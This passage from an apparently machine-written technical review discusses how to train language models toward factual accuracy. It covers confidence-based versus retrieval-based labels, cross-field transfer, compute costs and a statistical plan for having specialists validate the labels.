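| Aya | High-resource | 51.7% | 0.71 |
| Aya | Low-resource | 38.0% | 0.65 |

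Confidence is still informative in the low-resource languages, but less so. A label might compare two responses with 20 claims each, where one has two more correct claims. If Llama 3's figures held for claims in long responses, that label would be right 55% of the time in these languages instead of 58%. Earlier studies summarised in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) also found worse calibration in low-resource languages and in languages unlike English. Examples in several languages partly fixed this.

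When a language has only a small corpus, a developer can sometimes still check a claim by using a program to translate it and compare it with English pages. This won't work for local subjects that English pages don't cover, which are probably also the subjects the model knows least about.

There is much less evidence for law. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) used agreement across samples to train models to state their confidence, and its tests included 649 legal questions. The training target was the measured accuracy of answers with a given level of agreement, so training required questions with known answers. Stating confidence is also a different task from writing more accurate text. No study appears to have tried factuality labels of this kind on private company data.

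### Training in one field for use in another

The most encouraging training result comes from Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. They had models write about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms, then removed doubtful claims and trained the models on the remaining text, without preference pairs. One filter kept claims that a reference document supported, and another kept claims that a probe of the model's internal states rated as true.

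These are the shares of correct claims for medical terms. The random filter removes claims regardless of accuracy, which shows how much of the gain comes from shorter text.

| Model | Untrained | Random filter | Document filter | Probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 41.1% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 43.6% | 47.9% | 54.6% | 60.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2% | 41.2% | 57.9% | 65.1% |

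The probe filter scored higher than the document filter in all nine combinations of model and subject, although the difference was only 0.1 points for Llama-2 on plots. The document filter scored lower even though it left fewer errors in the training text. Claims that only the documents supported tended to be longer and more detailed, and training on them may teach a model to write details it doesn't know. The probes' advantage was generally largest for rarer subjects, which supports using internal signals on obscure topics.

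But the experiment still used a corpus. The probes learned from claims that a program had checked against documents on 151 to 250 other subjects in each field, and every subject had text from Wikipedia. Newman and colleagues add that if a model had no information about a field, the method might only train it to decline to answer. The responses also became much shorter. Mistral's biographies fell from about 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to write 29% of them.

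Training in one field sometimes helped in another. Mistral's accuracy on medical terms rose from 34.6% to 53.6% after training on probe-filtered biographies, compared with 68.8% after training on medical terms. Training on document-filtered biographies gave 52.9%, so most of this benefit doesn't depend on internal signals. Llama-2's accuracy on plots fell from 47.4% to 46.4% after training on probe-filtered medical terms.

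A developer without a corpus can also train a model on retrieval-verified labels from a well-documented field and use it in the undocumented one. Tian and colleagues found that such labels did about as well as confidence labels from the target field. Any claim that confidence labels are worth using in a new field should include this comparison.

### What "reference-free" still depends on

Computing a label from the model's own answers removes the document lookup, but the rest of the process still needs outside help:

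- **Claims and questions.** Tian and colleagues' labels worked less well without GPT-3.5. A company with confidential text may not be able to send it to an outside model, and a small local one may misread specialist terms.
- **Matching answers.** Word matching treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different, and grammatical endings can cause the same trouble in other languages.
- **Known answers.** Tuned judges, probes and thresholds for declining all need some examples that someone has already marked right or wrong.
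- **Evaluation.** Without a trusted reference or people who know the subject, a developer can see that the model has become more consistent but not whether it has become more accurate.

### Sampling costs and search costs

Confidence labels avoid searches, but they can still take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues measured about 52 searches per response for FActScore, with 55,700 tokens read and 5,700 written. Sampling 20 ten-token answers for each of 52 claims means writing 10,400 tokens, nearly twice as many as FActScore, although the model has much less to read. With P(True), the model reads each of the 52 claims once and writes almost nothing.

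Their own method, KLCF, is faster because it scores responses with a checklist and a trained scorer. They timed both rewards on 50 responses using two H100 GPUs:

| Reward | Time per response, run serially | Time per response, in parallel | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 seconds | 10.6 seconds | 52 |
| KLCF | 57 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 0 |

KLCF first needs about 20 hours of preparation on four GPUs. A training step then takes 212 seconds on 16 GPUs instead of 1,141, which makes up for the preparation after 78 steps in elapsed time, or about 20 steps in GPU hours. Because the preparation depends on Wikipedia, the time saved is a reason to use KLCF only if a corpus exists and searching it is slow.

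Retrieval-based checking has also become much faster. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to check a response from two minutes to less than five seconds by processing claims in batches and running searches in parallel. Chen, Asai and colleagues store up to ten web pages per prompt before training and compare the whole response with them in one pass. They report two to four times the throughput of checking each claim separately.

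Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that they lowered the share of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests and raised the number of correct facts per response by 23%. They also had to reward relevance, because an earlier version of the model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that they reduced the rate of false claims in long responses by 39.3%, with no loss of performance in mathematics or coding.

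The gains may be hard to reproduce. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained a model with the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and correct claims per response fell from 12.1 to 10.9. That run used a tenth as many training steps as the original, so it doesn't refute the published result. Where a good corpus exists, the case for retrieval is still stronger, because retrieval can catch errors that the model repeats.

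### Checking the labels in a new field

A developer can find out whether confidence works in a field before training on it. The check needs specialists, but not a corpus:

1. Collect prompts from real use, have the model answer them, and pick two claims at random from each of 150 responses.
2. Have two specialists mark all 300 claims independently as true, false, undecidable or not a claim, without seeing the confidence scores.
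3. Compute the AUROC on the claims they agree about.
4. Count the false claims among those with the highest confidence.
5. If the results look good, test the label on pairs of whole responses.

The human audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* is a useful model for the second step. Two of its authors marked the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on only 78%, and both judged that 24 of the items weren't claims. A developer can expect to lose some of the sample to such items.

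If 200 of the 300 claims are true and 100 are false, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.76. That is precise enough to tell a useful signal from a useless one.

AUROC can be high even when some confident claims are false, so these errors need a separate count. Suppose 100 of the 300 claims get the top score and 13 of those are false. If confidence ranks every other false claim below every true one, the AUROC is 0.90. The error rate among top-scoring claims is 13% in this sample, give or take seven points. Even if a sample of 100 had no errors, the true rate could still be about 3%.

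For pairs, the specialists mark every claim in two responses to the same prompt, and the developer counts how often the label prefers the more accurate one. With $n$ pairs and a measured agreement of $p$,

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the label agrees with the specialists on 120 of 200 pairs, $p$ is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.035, which gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. Random labels would agree about 50% of the time, with a standard error of about the same size, so agreement has to reach about 57% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A label that is right 60% of the time would reach 57% in about 80% of such tests, but one that is right 55% of the time would do so in only 28%. Detecting the weaker label 80% of the time would take about 780 pairs.

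The pairs should come from different prompts. If 200 pairs came from only ten prompts, and results from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much information as 69 independent pairs, and the margin of error would grow from seven points to 12. Pairs that the specialists score as equally accurate don't count towards the 200.

This is far more work than marking 300 claims. Two hundred pairs contain 400 responses, and one person would need 60 hours to check them at the nine minutes per biography that Min and colleagues reported. Shorter responses would take less time, and the specialists could skip claims that appear in both responses of a pair, as long as both have the same number of claims.

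After training, the same specialists should mark shuffled responses from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one. They should count correct claims, false claims and refusals separately.
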